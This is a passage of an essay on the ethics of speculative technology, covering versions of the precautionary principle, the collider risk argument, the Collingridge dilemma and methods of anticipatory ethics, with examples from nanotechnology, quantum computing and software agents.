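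Stoner describes how imagined cases can be misused. In the ticking-bomb case, a terrorist has hidden a bomb that will kill a million people, and torturing him is the only reliable way to find it. Someone who would allow torture here learns that she does not think it wrong in every possible situation, but the case gives her no evidence that the police ever face such a situation or would recognise it if they did. Politicians and lawyers have nonetheless used the case to argue that government agents should be free to torture, which Stoner calls malpractice. He also mentions that Drexler came to regret writing about grey goo, because fear of it was interfering with research that had nothing to do with self-copying machines.

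The same limit applies to imagined AI takeovers used as tests of values, and to the artificial placenta. An ethicist can imagine the device to work out what she thinks a right to abortion protects, even if engineers never build one. But a health minister deciding whether to set money aside for it has to ask engineers whether it can be built.

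## Precaution when probabilities are unknown

Engineers sometimes cannot estimate how probable an outcome is. The National Research Council's committee found it very difficult to predict how reliable molecular manufacturing would be, and nobody could put a number on the chance of grey goo. Decision theorists call a situation a *risk* when people know the possible outcomes and have good evidence for the probability of each, as when they roll a die, and *uncertainty* when they lack the probabilities. Hansson (2005), in *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, thought that nanotechnology was worse than uncertain, because people did not even know what the devices would look like or what might follow from them.

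Calculating an expected value requires probabilities, so when these are unknown, some defenders of speculative ethics appeal instead to the precautionary principle, a family of rules that call for protective action against a serious threat before anyone has proved it exists. If people should act on a threat without proof, ethicists can surely think about it without proof too.

The precautionary principle comes from environmental law. *New Technologies, Common Sense and the Paradoxical Precautionary Principle* (Clarke, 2009) traces it to Sweden and West Germany in the late 1960s, and in 1987 the countries around the North Sea wrote it into a treaty on pollution. Its supporters often cite asbestos. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* explains that regulators disregarded the danger because no one had proved that asbestos caused lung disease, and by the time someone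 had, it was often too late to prevent severe damage.

### Damage, knowledge and remedy

In 2002 the philosopher Neil Manson argued that every version of the principle has the same structure, which Turner and Hartzell (2004), in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, summarise. A *damage condition* specifies the harm that an activity might do. A *knowledge condition* specifies how much people must know about the link between the activity and the harm. If both conditions hold, the rule prescribes a *remedy*, which can be anything from more research to a ban. Three well-known versions show how much the parts can vary:

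| Version | Damage | Knowledge | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio Declaration, 1992 | Serious or irreversible damage | Less than full scientific certainty | Do not use the uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures |
| Seas at Risk conference, 1994 | A serious enough worst case | A small doubt about safety | Stop the activity |
| Wingspread Statement, 1998 | Any harm to health or the environment | A threat, even if some causes and effects are unproven | Take precautionary measures |

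The Rio version requires very little. Clarke thinks it only stops people from leaving out a danger because it is unproven, so it is compatible with cost-benefit analysis, which adds up the costs and benefits of each option, weighted by their probabilities. Turner and Hartzell note that a company could comply with it while doing nothing, as long as it gave an excuse other than lack of proof.

The Seas at Risk version is much stronger, because it ignores what people would lose by stopping. It would also give speculative ethics the most support, since one can raise a small doubt about the safety of almost any imagined technology, but the rule is too strong to be usable.

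### How the rule contradicts itself

Manson examined the "catastrophe principle", his name for the version of the precautionary principle with the weakest knowledge condition. Under this rule, if an activity could possibly lead to a catastrophe, we must take precautions against it. "Possibly" here means only that nothing we know rules out the catastrophe.

The precautions might also lead to a catastrophe. Suppose a government is deciding whether to ban research on molecular manufacturing. The research might produce self-copying machines that escape and consume the living world. But there might also be a plague that only tiny medical machines could cure. No one has reason to expect such a plague, but nothing rules it out.

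| | If copying machines would escape | If the plague would come | If neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow the research | Catastrophe | Doctors cure the plague | Ordinary benefits |
| Ban the research | Safety | Catastrophe | No benefits |

The first column rules out allowing the research, and the second rules out banning it. A compromise, such as confining the research to a few laboratories, would not help, because the research could still go wrong or be too slow to stop the plague. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, calls the strong principle "literally paralyzing" for this reason. If the government knew that an escape was a hundred times more likely than the plague, it could reasonably choose a ban, but the strong principle makes no use of that information because it considers only whether a harm is possible.

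Manson compared this with a familiar objection to Pascal's wager. Pascal argued that people should believe in God as a precaution, since unbelievers might suffer for ever. The objection is that, for all anyone knows, God rewards people who follow the evidence and punishes those who believe out of prudence. Manson's example was the Kyoto Protocol. Climate change might be disastrous for the United States, but deep cuts in emissions might cause a depression, then chaos, and eventually a dictatorship.

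Clarke gives two reasons why people often miss the contradiction. They apply the principle to the activity that worries them but don't think to apply it to the remedy. They also judge dangers by how easily examples come to mind, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. Grey goo is much easier to picture than a plague we can't cure because nobody built the machine we needed.

The principle can also look like common sense. The philosopher Per Sandin describes a hiker who won't drink from a mountain stream because there may be a dead reindeer upstream. Clarke replies that this hiker can afford to ignore the dangers of not drinking because they are small. If he were badly dehydrated, he would strongly want to drink and would weigh the two dangers against each other.

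The obvious repair is to require some evidence before the rule applies, but it is difficult to say how much. Turner and Hartzell call this the "threshold problem". If we require too little, the contradiction returns, and if we require too much, the rule no longer applies to the uncertain cases people wanted it for.

### Credible threats

In 2006, the philosophers John Weckert and James Moor applied the precautionary principle to nanotechnology and proposed considering only "credible" threats. This excludes the plague in the table, since no one has described how it would arise or why only tiny machines could cure it.

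Roache objected that such a rule would ignore some dangers that even cost-benefit analysis would count. Suppose there is one chance in 100,000 that an accident will kill a billion people. The expected loss is 10,000 lives, so cost-benefit analysis would favour spending a good deal on prevention. If we dismiss the accident as not credible, we spend nothing. This is an awkward result, because people usually adopt the precautionary principle to be more careful than cost-benefit analysis would make them.

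The objection works if "credible" means "fairly probable", but it could mean that there is some positive reason to take the threat seriously, such as a known mechanism. David Resnik, another defender of precaution, requires a threat to be plausible in roughly this sense, and according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy he accepts that a threat can be plausible even if we think it almost impossible. An asteroid strike, for example, is credible but improbable in any given year. Roache's example also requires a probability. When nobody can supply one, a cost-benefit analysis cannot include the danger either, unless someone guesses.

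European law draws a similar line. The legal scholars Deryck Beyleveld and Roger Brownsword discuss a case Pfizer brought over an antibiotic in animal feed, in which the court held that precaution may not rest on "mere conjecture" but does not require full proof. This leaves a wide range in between where regulators have to use their judgement.

Weckert and Moor also proposed a way to decide when an activity and its remedy both threaten harm. Most moral philosophers think our duty not to harm people is generally stronger than our duty to help them. A government that allows dangerous research may cause harm, while one that bans useful research only fails to provide a benefit. On their proposal, the government should therefore ban the research, other things being equal.

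Clarke has two objections to this. The first is that sometimes both options involve the same kind of duty. In the Kyoto case, the United States has helped cause climate change, but it is also largely responsible for the social conditions that might turn economic hardship into unrest. The second is that a duty to help can outweigh a duty not to harm. If a well-meaning bystander is about to set off a bomb by accident, and the only way to stop him is to knock him out with a rock, it seems right to throw the rock.

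A ban is also probably more than a failure to help. If a government stops a scientist from developing a cure she would otherwise have produced, it has done something to her patients, who could fairly say that it harmed them.

### The least bad worst case

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner rebuilt the principle from a rule called *maximin*, under which we choose the option whose worst possible outcome is the least bad. Because this rule compares the options, it avoids the contradiction of forbidding all of them at once.

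Maximin is a poor rule for everyday life. The economist John Harsanyi imagined someone in New York who can take a dull, badly paid job there or an excellent one in Chicago. To reach Chicago in time she must fly, and the plane might crash. Maximin tells her to stay in New York for ever. Gardiner therefore follows the philosopher John Rawls in limiting the rule to special circumstances, and adds the last of these conditions himself:

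1. People have no reliable information about the probabilities.
2. They care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
3. The options they reject could have outcomes that they can hardly accept.
4. The outcomes they consider are realistic.

The traveller's case doesn't meet the first two conditions, since she knows crashes are very rare and cares a great deal about the better job. Gardiner thinks buying insurance fits his principle well. A householder pays a premium she will hardly miss to avoid a loss that could ruin her.

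Condition 2 excludes many of the cases in which people appeal to precaution. Clarke's example is genetically modified crops. Supporters say the crops could help feed the world, and opponents reply that they won't, or that farmers can feed it by other means. Gardiner reads this as a dispute about whether condition 2 holds. Clarke finds this reading implausible, because the opponents are not saying that we should care little about hunger. A ban on molecular manufacturing would be even harder to justify on Gardiner's terms, because its promoters expected it to cure most diseases and end poverty. One would first have to show that these hopes were unfounded.

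Condition 4 excludes unrealistic outcomes, much as "credible" did for Weckert and Moor. If we include an unrealistic plague in the table, the ban also has a catastrophic worst case, and maximin no longer favours it. Gardiner admits that he has no principled way to separate realistic outcomes from unrealistic ones. The best available test is probably whether someone can trace a path from present conditions to the outcome, a test that climate forecasts pass.

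Cautious people may also disagree about which rule is the cautious one. In an example of Hansson's, a lake seems to be dying. Adding an iron compound might save it, but would do some harm to animals that drink the water. Experts disagree about whether the iron would work. If the death of the lake counts as −12 and the harm to animals as −5, the results are:

| | Only iron can save the lake | The lake recovers anyway | The lake dies anyway |
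|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

The worst result of adding iron is −17 and the worst result of doing nothing is −12, so under maximin we should do nothing. Under another rule, *minimax regret*, we compare each result with the best we could have had in the same circumstances, and choose the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. If we do nothing and only iron could have saved the lake, we end up 7 points worse off than we needed to be. Adding iron can never leave us more than 5 points worse off, so under this rule we should add it. Hansson regards maximin as the truly precautionary rule because it avoids the worst case. Supporters of minimax regret prefer it because it gives some weight to the benefits that caution would sacrifice.

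Philosophers still disagree about whether any rule of this kind is acceptable. Martin Peterson argued in 2006 that the precautionary principle conflicts with other requirements of rational choice. *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* disputes three of his premises, while *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* extends his result to cases where probabilities are deeply uncertain or the values at stake cannot be measured on one scale. *There is no core to precaution* argues that no single formula captures precaution and that the varied practices of navigators are a better model. Steigleder, Keyserlingk and Richter (2024) nevertheless report in *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change* that philosophers increasingly advocate a narrower principle that applies only to catastrophes. They trace this proposal to Gardiner.

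### Hansson's tests for mere possibilities

Hansson tests people's arguments without first choosing a general rule for decisions. A mere possibility argument against a technology has the form "A can lead to B, B would be bad, so we should not do A." The argument for a technology has the same form, except that B would be good and the conclusion is that we should do A.

He does not think such arguments are always mistaken. Suppose a visitor to an arms factory picks up a new pistol, puts it to his head and is about to pull the trigger for fun. Someone says, "Do not pull the trigger. You never know, it can be loaded." There is no reason to believe that it is loaded, but he should obviously put it down. Now suppose someone wants to stop research on tiny devices that would carry drugs to a diseased organ, because they may turn out to be poisonous after many years of use. This is much less persuasive,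 because the visitor loses nothing by putting the pistol down, whereas stopping the research might deprive patients of a cure that present treatments cannot offer.

Hansson's *test of alternative effects* is to look for an opposite effect of the same technology that is at least as plausible and important. Brain implants might let someone control another person's behaviour, but they might also let disabled people move again. Insect-sized flying robots might carry out attacks, but they might also gather intelligence, and governments that knew more about one another might go to war less often. A critic could answer that terrorists would use the robots too, and a supporter could reply that the same robots would make terrorists easier to find. Hansson does not decide who is right, but the exchange reveals each side's assumptions. If the opposite effects are equally weighty, the arguments cancel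 out and do not show what we should do.

The *test of alternative causes* is whether the effect would be just as plausible without the technology. Some critics feared a "nano divide" between people who have nanotechnology and people who don't, but any useful new technology, including whatever governments would fund instead, could create such a divide. Supporters made the same mistake when they promised cheap desalination, since nobody knew whether it would come from nanotechnology or something else, such as biotechnology.

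Grey goo passes the test of alternative causes, because it is hard to see how it could happen without self-copying machines. Whether it passes the other test depends on how much one proposes to ban. A ban on all molecular manufacturing would give up possible cures and a possible end to poverty, for which the evidence is about as thin as it is for grey goo. A narrower ban would cover only machines that copy themselves while living off their surroundings. *Applying the Precautionary Principle to Nanotechnology*, published by IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, describes such machines as difficult to build and mostly useless. If that is right, banning them would give up very little, and Gardiner's second condition is also met. A narrow ban can therefore be reasonable even though a ban on the whole field is not.

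The tests are hard to apply when both possibilities are remote, because they require us to judge whether one is less plausible than the other. They also apply only where better evidence is missing. Early in the history of asbestos, if someone had merely said that it might damage the lungs, others could have replied equally well that it might save people from fires. Her argument would have failed without evidence about asbestos's effects on the lungs.

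### Listening to prophets of doom

The German philosopher Hans Jonas argued in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1984) that, because the long-term effects of technology are so uncertain, we should give more weight to a "prophecy of doom" than to a "prophecy of bliss". One reason to agree is that humanity can usually manage without a benefit it never had, but could not recover from a disaster that killed everyone.

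Turner and Hartzell complain that Jonas does not say how much more heed we should give to forecasts of harm than to forecasts of benefit. Suppose one forecast is that a technology will kill 10 million people, another is that it will save 30 million, and we find them equally credible. We should go ahead if we count the deaths double, but not if we count them four times over.

The main objection is that the rule would distort what people believe. The bioethicists John Harris and Søren Holm argued that anyone who discounts evidence on one side will end up with a false picture of the world, which may eventually do more harm than the caution prevents. Defenders answer that regulators have a different job from scientists. When toxicologists set a safe dose for humans, they usually take a dose found acceptable in animals and divide it by 100. They can do this without believing that people are 100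 times more sensitive than the test animals, because the margin changes what regulators permit and not the evidence itself.

This answer seems right for regulators, but it is less helpful to an ethicist who writes about the future, because she mainly influences what other people believe. If she gives the bad forecast extra weight without saying so, her readers will mistake her caution for a prediction, which was Nordmann's complaint about foreshortening. She could avoid this by stating the evidence first and then making the case for caution separately.

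Jean-Pierre Dupuy goes further than Jonas with his enlightened doomsaying, in which we treat the catastrophe as our fixed future. In his 2002 book, published in English as *How to Think About Catastrophe* (Dupuy, 2022), he also criticises the precautionary principle. According to a review by Benjamin Delannoy, he stresses the principle's "self-contradictory" character.

Enlightened doomsaying raises a puzzle, because a prophet of doom whose warning averts the disaster has made a false prediction. Dupuy (2020), in *Les paradoxes de la prophétie de malheur*, quotes Jonas as saying that people prophesy doom to prevent it, and that it would be the height of injustice to mock them afterwards because the worst never happened. Dupuy's example is the biblical Jonah, whom God orders to announce the destruction of Nineveh. Jonah runs away because he foresees that the people will repent and God will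 spare them, which would leave him looking like a false prophet.

Dupuy's proposed solution is a different conception of time, which he calls "projected time". In it, the past and the future form a loop, so that we look back from after the catastrophe and ask what we could have done to prevent it. He hopes this lets a prophecy remain true and still help to avert what it foretells.

It is difficult to see how a catastrophe could be both fixed and preventable, since nothing we do could prevent a fixed one. The proposal also gives no way to choose which catastrophe to treat as our fate. A government could imagine looking back from a world of grey goo, or from one where millions died of a plague it had forbidden scientists to cure, and the two would support opposite policies. But looking back is useful even without the theory of time. Planners can suppose that a disaster has happened and work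 out how, even if they think it improbable, and this often reveals weaknesses they would otherwise miss.

### The colliders and the safety argument

The proposals so far apply mainly when the probability of harm is unknown, but physicists did offer probabilities for the danger from particle colliders, machines that smash particles together at nearly the speed of light. Some people feared that a collision might create a black hole that swallowed the Earth. Others feared a "strangelet", a clump of exotic matter that would convert everything it touched into more of itself. These worries first arose over the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York and returned before the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva started up in 2008.

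The estimates were often tiny. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10^-40 at a conference in Oxford. That is far less than the chance of randomly picking one particular grain of sand from all the world's beaches twice in a row.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out that such a figure is the probability of disaster *if the argument behind it is sound*. Let X be the catastrophe and A the soundness of the safety argument. Then:

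P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

The first product is the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound, multiplied by the probability that it is sound. The second covers the case where the argument contains a mistake. Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. We think there is one chance in 1,000 that the argument is flawed, and that even if it is, there is only one chance in 1,000 of catastrophe. Then:

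P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

The risk is now about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. Making the report's estimate smaller barely helps. The next table assumes that the chance of a flaw is only one in 10,000, and that the chance of catastrophe given a flaw is still one in 1,000:

| Risk if the argument is sound | Overall risk |
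|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | about 1 in 10 |
| 1 in a million | about 1 in 909,000 |
| 1 in a billion | about 1 in 9.9 million |
| 1 in 10^40 | about 1 in 10 million |

For a large risk, the possibility of a mistake in the argument hardly matters. But lowering the estimated probability from one in a billion to one in 10^40 lowers the overall risk by only about 1%. To lower it further, physicists would have to make the argument more reliable.

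Serious scientists make mistakes of this kind. In 1954 American weapons designers expected a nuclear test called Castle Bravo to release the energy of 4 to 8 megatons of TNT. It released 15 because they had overlooked a reaction involving one form of lithium. Fallout from the test killed a Japanese fisherman. Ord and colleagues also cite an estimate that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted.

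The risk estimates for the New York collider also had problems. One team put the risk of a dangerous strangelet below two in a billion per year, but its argument had about 30 steps. If each step had one chance in 10,000 of containing an error, the chance of at least one error was about 0.3%. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) recounts that another team put the probability of catastrophe below one in 5,000 on one set of assumptions, and called this "a comfortable margin of error". After the physicist Adrian Kent criticised the analysis, that team changed the figure to one in 50,000 and no longer claimed to know what risk was acceptable. These figures were upper limits, so the real risk could have been far lower. But with 6.5 billion people alive, a risk as high as one in 50,000 would mean an expected 130,000 deaths.

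Physicists had reasoned that the collider was safe because cosmic rays cause similar collisions all the time and the Earth has survived them. This reasoning contained a subtler mistake, which went unnoticed for longer. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Bostrom noted that people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so they would see the same record of survival even if most planets had perished. They corrected for this using evidence about when planets form, and concluded that the risk was below one in a trillion per year.

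Ord and colleagues asked what we would have to believe to accept the risk from the Large Hadron Collider. If we would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths, for example, and 6.5 billion lives are at stake, the probability of catastrophe must be below about 1.5 in 10 million. If the chance that the safety argument is flawed is one in 10,000, the probability of catastrophe given a flaw must be below 0.15%. They thought it overly bold to assume such a low figure without a substantive argument.

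That last probability is the weakest point in their case, because a flaw in a safety argument is not necessarily evidence of danger. If an engineer makes a mistake in proving that a bridge will stand, the bridge will most likely stand anyway. The mistake about cosmic rays was similar, since correcting it lowered the limit on the risk from the earlier two in a billion. So 0.15% may well be reasonable, or even too high, but Ord and colleagues are right that it needs to be argued for.

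The best way to reduce the problem is to find several independent arguments. Mangano and Steven Giddings did this in their safety study. They argued that tiny black holes would evaporate at once. Any that did not would probably keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have produced charged black holes that stopped inside the Earth without destroying it. Any that were stable and neutral would either grow too slowly to matter or would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. If each argument had a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and they were fully independent, all three would fail only one time in a billion. But they share some physics. If the chance of an error that would invalidate all three is one in 100,000, the chance that all three fail is at least that high.

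Some critics thought that this reasoning would prohibit everything, since no one can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answered that there is no plausible way for a dropped pencil to destroy the world, and that it seems just as likely that not dropping it would. This is much the same as Hansson's test of alternative effects. The collider is a harder case, because physicists had described a way it might be dangerous and then given reasons to think it would not be.

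The formula also applies to frightening arguments. Suppose someone argues that grey goo is 99% certain. If we think the argument has a 10% chance of being sound, and otherwise put the risk at 0.1%, the overall risk is about 10%. This is still alarming, but it depends almost entirely on our trust in the argument, so we should check the argument first.

The Large Hadron Collider has been running, with long breaks, for well over a decade without a catastrophe. This is almost no evidence of who was right, because a catastrophe would have been very unlikely even if the risk had been one in 10 million.

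### Investigation before prohibition

Ord and colleagues wanted other people to check the collider risk calculations independently. They also wanted one group of experts to assess the risk as objectively as possible while another tried to show that there was a danger, with each group repeatedly criticising the other's work. They did not conclude that physicists should abandon the collider. These measures are much easier to justify by precaution than a ban would be.

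Investigating a possible catastrophe seldom risks causing one. The philosopher Daniel Steel requires that a precautionary rule never recommend against the measure it prescribes. If the bare possibility of catastrophe is enough to trigger the rule, a ban on molecular manufacturing fails this requirement, because the ban might also be disastrous. A study of whether self-copying machines could escape would usually pass, since other research can continue in the meantime. One exception would be building such a machine to see whether it escapes, because the experiment would create the danger it was meant to study.

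Investigation can also supply the missing probabilities. The economist Alan Randall argues that a good remedy should both protect people and produce evidence about the threat, and that we need less evidence to justify a remedy that is likely to produce more. The visitor in the arms factory, for example, can open the pistol and look inside instead of firing it or banning pistols.

But he should not fire it while he is looking. If an activity could soon do irreversible harm, investigating it may require a temporary pause. And people who profit from an activity can call for study after study to delay regulation, which is what the Rio Declaration was meant to prevent. A duty to investigate therefore needs a deadline, or at least some agreement about which results would justify stronger action. Prohibition is easiest to defend when it is narrow and we lose little by it, as with a ban on machines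 that feed on their surroundings.

This is a good reason to think about improbable dangers, but not about all of them. Hansson observes that people can invent an unlimited number of mere possibilities. Ethicists cannot study them all, and Nordmann and Rip were right that ethicists' time has other uses. An ethicist could reasonably spend an afternoon checking whether a scenario has a plausible mechanism and whether an equally plausible scenario supports the opposite conclusion, and spend months on it only if it passes both checks. With molecular manufacturing, she would soon reach questions that only an experiment could answer, such as whether anyone can make a complex device assemble itself.

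## Early influence on design

Some defenders of speculative ethics argue that ethicists should start early, even with poor information, because that is when people can still change a technology's design. Waiting might be reasonable when only an experiment can answer a question about a new technology, but engineers and investors will probably not wait for the result. By the time anyone knows how the technology behaves, companies may have built factories for it and customers may depend on it.

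### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge described the problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted by Evgeny Morozov in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?*, 2012). Once the need is apparent, change has become "expensive, difficult and time consuming", partly because people have to replace machines and retrain workers. Change also becomes politically harder, *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains, because interest groups form around a technology and obstruct control at about the time its risks become clear enough to show which controls would help.

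The defence turns this dilemma into an argument:

1. People can change a technology most easily while it is new.
2. They learn most of what it does only after it is in wide use.
3. So ethicists who wait for certainty will give their advice when little can change.
4. They should therefore start earlier, when they have to speculate.

Leaded petrol fits premise 1 well. American companies began selling it in 1923, refiners and car makers designed their products around it, and the United States did not finish removing lead from car fuel until 1996. It fits premise 2 badly. Workers who made the additive died of lead poisoning in 1924, and in 1925 the physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that exhaust fumes would slowly poison people in cities and predicted that nearly everyone would be using the fuel before the public noticed the danger. Officials had a good warning in time and did not act on it,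 so an early warning is of little use unless somebody has the power and the will to respond.

Premise 1 has exceptions too. Refrigerators and spray cans worldwide depended on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which damage the ozone layer, but rich countries ended nearly all CFC production within a decade of signing a treaty in 1987. Chemical companies had found substitutes, which made a late change fairly cheap. Software varies even more in how hard it is to change. A company can alter a program on millions of phones overnight, but it cannot take back a program that people have copied. How hard a technology is to change therefore depends on its age, whether there is a substitute, and whether anyone still controls it.

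The step from 3 to 4 also needs a further premise, that early speculation is good enough to help. Suppose that an ethicist gets one chance to recommend a change to a design. These figures are invented:

| When she advises | Chance that she recommends the right change | Harm the change could still prevent | Expected harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| During research | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| At the prototype | 50% | 60% | 30% |
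| In wide use | 95% | 15% | about 14% |

With these figures, she does best at the prototype stage and worst during research, even though the design is most open to change during research. The result would be different with other figures. The dilemma shows that waiting has a drawback, but not that the earliest advice is the best.

Collingridge recommended choosing technologies that people can correct cheaply if they turn out to be mistakes, a property he called corrigibility, rather than relying on better forecasts. In *Ethics Readiness of Technology*, Eline de Jong (2025) argues that this may not be enough. To decide what to make adjustable, designers must foresee which problems may arise, and they lack that knowledge. In practice, she says, flexibility often shrinks to a periodic review. Some dangers also come from a technology's basic function. A large quantum computer, for example, would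 do certain calculations so much faster than ordinary machines that it could break much of the encryption that now protects data, and making the computer more adjustable would not prevent this.

Her last example is less damaging than it looks, because the flexible part can be somewhere else. If programmers write banking software so that its encryption method can be replaced, the bank can respond to a quantum computer without rebuilding everything. But they would only write it this way if somebody had told them that such a computer was possible. So Collingridge's remedy also relies on some speculation, though much less than a detailed forecast would.

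### Acting while a technology is in the making

James Moor argued in 2005 that emerging technologies need better ethics. He divided a technological revolution into three stages: introduction, permeation and power. In computing, for example, only a few laboratories and large organisations owned computers at the introduction stage, but by the power stage computers affected almost everyone. Moor proposed that ethical problems multiply as a technology's social impact grows, because people can do new things for which they have no policy. He did not expect ethicists to foresee all these problems. He wanted them to keep working throughout a revolution, collaborate more closely with scientists and engineers, and make their analyses more sophisticated.

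This is sensible, but it does not tell an ethicist what to look at before there is a product. Deborah Johnson took up that question in a 2007 essay on nanotechnology and technology "in the making". She relied on studies of how technologies develop, which suggest that the outcome is not fixed in advance. Scientists, funders, companies, regulators and users all influence what a technology becomes, and their practices and arrangements are part of it, along with the physical devices. Ethicists can influence it too. Johnson warned, however, that an ethicist who works beside engineers may adopt their point of view, or become so absorbed in improving the project that she stops asking whether it deserves public money.

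In 2011 Johnson applied what she called anticipatory ethics to software agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence from the people who use them. Some writers feared that nobody would be responsible for what such programs did. Johnson replied that whether anyone is responsible depends on people's decisions. Suppose a program trades shares for a bank and causes a crash. Whether anyone has to answer for it depends on whether the bank kept records, whether an employee had to approve large trades, and what the bank's contract with the software company says. All of these are easier to arrange before the bank starts using the program. Her argument depends only on the modest forecast that people will delegate more tasks to software, which has turned out to be correct.

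Philip Brey's method, published in 2012, is the most systematic of the three. He examines a technology at three levels:

- **The technology:** what follows from the technique itself, whatever anyone builds with it.
- **The artefacts:** the devices and procedures that engineers might develop from it.
- **The applications:** the ways in which particular people might use those devices, and for what.

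At the level of the technology, any face recognition system can identify people without their cooperation. At the level of artefacts, a phone that stores its owner's face only on the device raises fewer problems than a doorbell that sends every visitor's face to a company. At the level of applications, unlocking one's own phone is very different from searching a crowd for protesters. To anticipate the artefacts and applications, Brey would ask engineers what they expect to build and consult forecasts by futures researchers. The ethicist then compares the results with a list of moral values and principles and decides how serious each problem is. After that, she can suggest changes to the design or say who should be responsible for what.

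Separating the levels makes it easier to see where the speculation is. An ethicist in 1995 could have been confident that face recognition would threaten anonymity, but she would have guessed poorly about its use in doorbells. This is a problem for the defence because many important design choices, such as where to store the images, concern artefacts, and she knows little about those until engineers have started building them.

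### Matching the method to the stage

De Jong addresses this difficulty by distinguishing two kinds of ethics. *Outcomes-oriented* ethics assesses what a technology may do, and includes Brey's method and techno-moral scenarios. *Meaning-oriented* ethics examines how people already talk about a technology: what they promise, what they assume, whose wishes the promises reflect, and which concepts the technology might upset. Meaning-oriented work needs fewer forecasts because the promises already exist.

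She then relates both to a technology readiness scale that NASA devised and the European Commission uses when funding research. The scale runs from 1, basic research, to 9, a product on the market. She defines "ethics readiness" as how ready a technology is for detailed ethical scrutiny, and thinks it rises as the technology matures.

| Technology readiness | What exists | Suitable ethics |
|---|---|---|
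| 1–3 | Research, up to a proof of concept | Mainly meaning-oriented |
| 4–6 | Tests and prototypes | Both, with growing attention to outcomes |
| 7–9 | Demonstrations, then a product | Mainly outcomes-oriented |

De Jong applies this to quantum technologies. She puts quantum computing and communication at levels 1 to 3, and quantum sensors, which make very fine measurements, somewhere between the middle and the top of the scale. Ethicists should therefore be studying the promises people make about quantum computers and the consequences of quantum sensors. She finds that they mostly write about the consequences of the computers instead and rather neglect the sensors, perhaps because the computers make a better story. Her finding resembles Nordmann and Rip's complaint about nanoethics, and her approach gives ethicists a definite way to address it.

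Encryption is a difficult case for de Jong's framework. She places the quantum computer near the bottom of the scale, but governments are already preparing to replace encryption methods that such a computer could break. She allows that very severe consequences may justify an exception if people's expectations are realistic and well supported, and she leaves the exact conditions to further research.

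A rule from the cryptographer Michele Mosca suggests what one of those conditions might be. Spies can copy encrypted messages now and read them once they have a quantum computer that can break the encryption. Suppose medical records must stay secret for 15 years and hospitals need 10 years to change their encryption. Records that a hospital encrypts the old way just before it finishes the change will need protection until 25 years from now. If such a computer could arrive sooner, the hospital should start immediately. The right time to start depends on how long people need to respond and the earliest plausible date of the danger, so it can come long before anyone has a prototype.

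The readiness scale also measures only one side of Collingridge's dilemma. It indicates how much people can find out about a technology's consequences, but by levels 7 to 9, when they can study these in detail, engineers have settled most of the design. If early influence is the aim, the middle levels matter most. A general-purpose technology is hard to place at a single level. A language model, for example, may be at level 9 as an assistant for writing letters but at level 1 for a use that nobody has yet tried.

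### Adaptive institutions instead of imagined futures

Nordmann thinks trying to get ahead of technology is a mistake. In his 2014 paper on anticipation, he objects even to treating the Collingridge dilemma as a problem to solve. In his view, people who look for the right moment to intervene, neither too early nor too late, are trying to control history, which he calls hubris.

Nordmann argues that people can be prepared without knowing the future. He recounts a test in which physics students ran across a basketball court and tried to drop a ball onto a marked spot. The students knew about inertia, but many let go directly above the spot, and the ball carried on past it. Basketball players do much better without thinking about physics. Pilots, firefighters and learner drivers also practise for things that have not happened to them, but Nordmann says these are accidents that can happen in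 the world as we know it. He thinks people respond best when they take nothing for granted, learn quickly from one another and have adaptive institutions. He would rather consult historians than writers of scenarios, because history shows how seldom things turn out as planned.

He adds that imagining the future can make people overlook the present. His example is fracking, in which companies force liquid into rock to release oil or gas. The technique was decades old, but he says it surprised policy makers because they expected the latest science to determine where energy would come from.

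The fracking example seems to show that policy makers imagined the wrong things, not that they imagined too much. Someone who asked in 1995 what would happen if an old drilling method became cheap would have been writing a useful scenario. The firefighters are also an awkward example for Nordmann, because one of the accidents he says they train for is an aeroplane crashing into a nuclear power plant. He says people know that such events might happen because versions of them have happened before, but no airliner has hit a nuclear reactor. Planners combined two familiar things into an unprecedented event, and many speculative scenarios do the same. His line between the known world and an imagined future is therefore less sharp than his argument requires.

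His positive advice is better than his examples. Spare hospital beds help in any epidemic, including one nobody imagined, whereas a plan for one virus may be useless against another. But an institution can learn from its mistakes only if it survives them and can remedy them before the harm is done. Adaptive institutions would have coped well with most surprises of the early internet, but they would cope badly with the copied medical records, because by the time the first spy reads one, nobody can make the others secret again.

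The *Journal of Responsible Innovation* printed several replies in the same issue. James Wilsdon, in *From foresight to hindsight*, agreed with Nordmann about the value of history and asked what skills governments would need to anticipate well, and how their institutions would have to change. Simone van der Burg (2014), in *On the Hermeneutic Need for Future Anticipation*, defended anticipation as part of interpreting a technology. De Jong cites her to support the view that how people talk about a technology's future influences the whole later debate. If this is right, nobody can avoid imagining the future. An engineer who decides what a prototype is for has already pictured someone using it, and if ethicists say nothing, her picture shapes the design.

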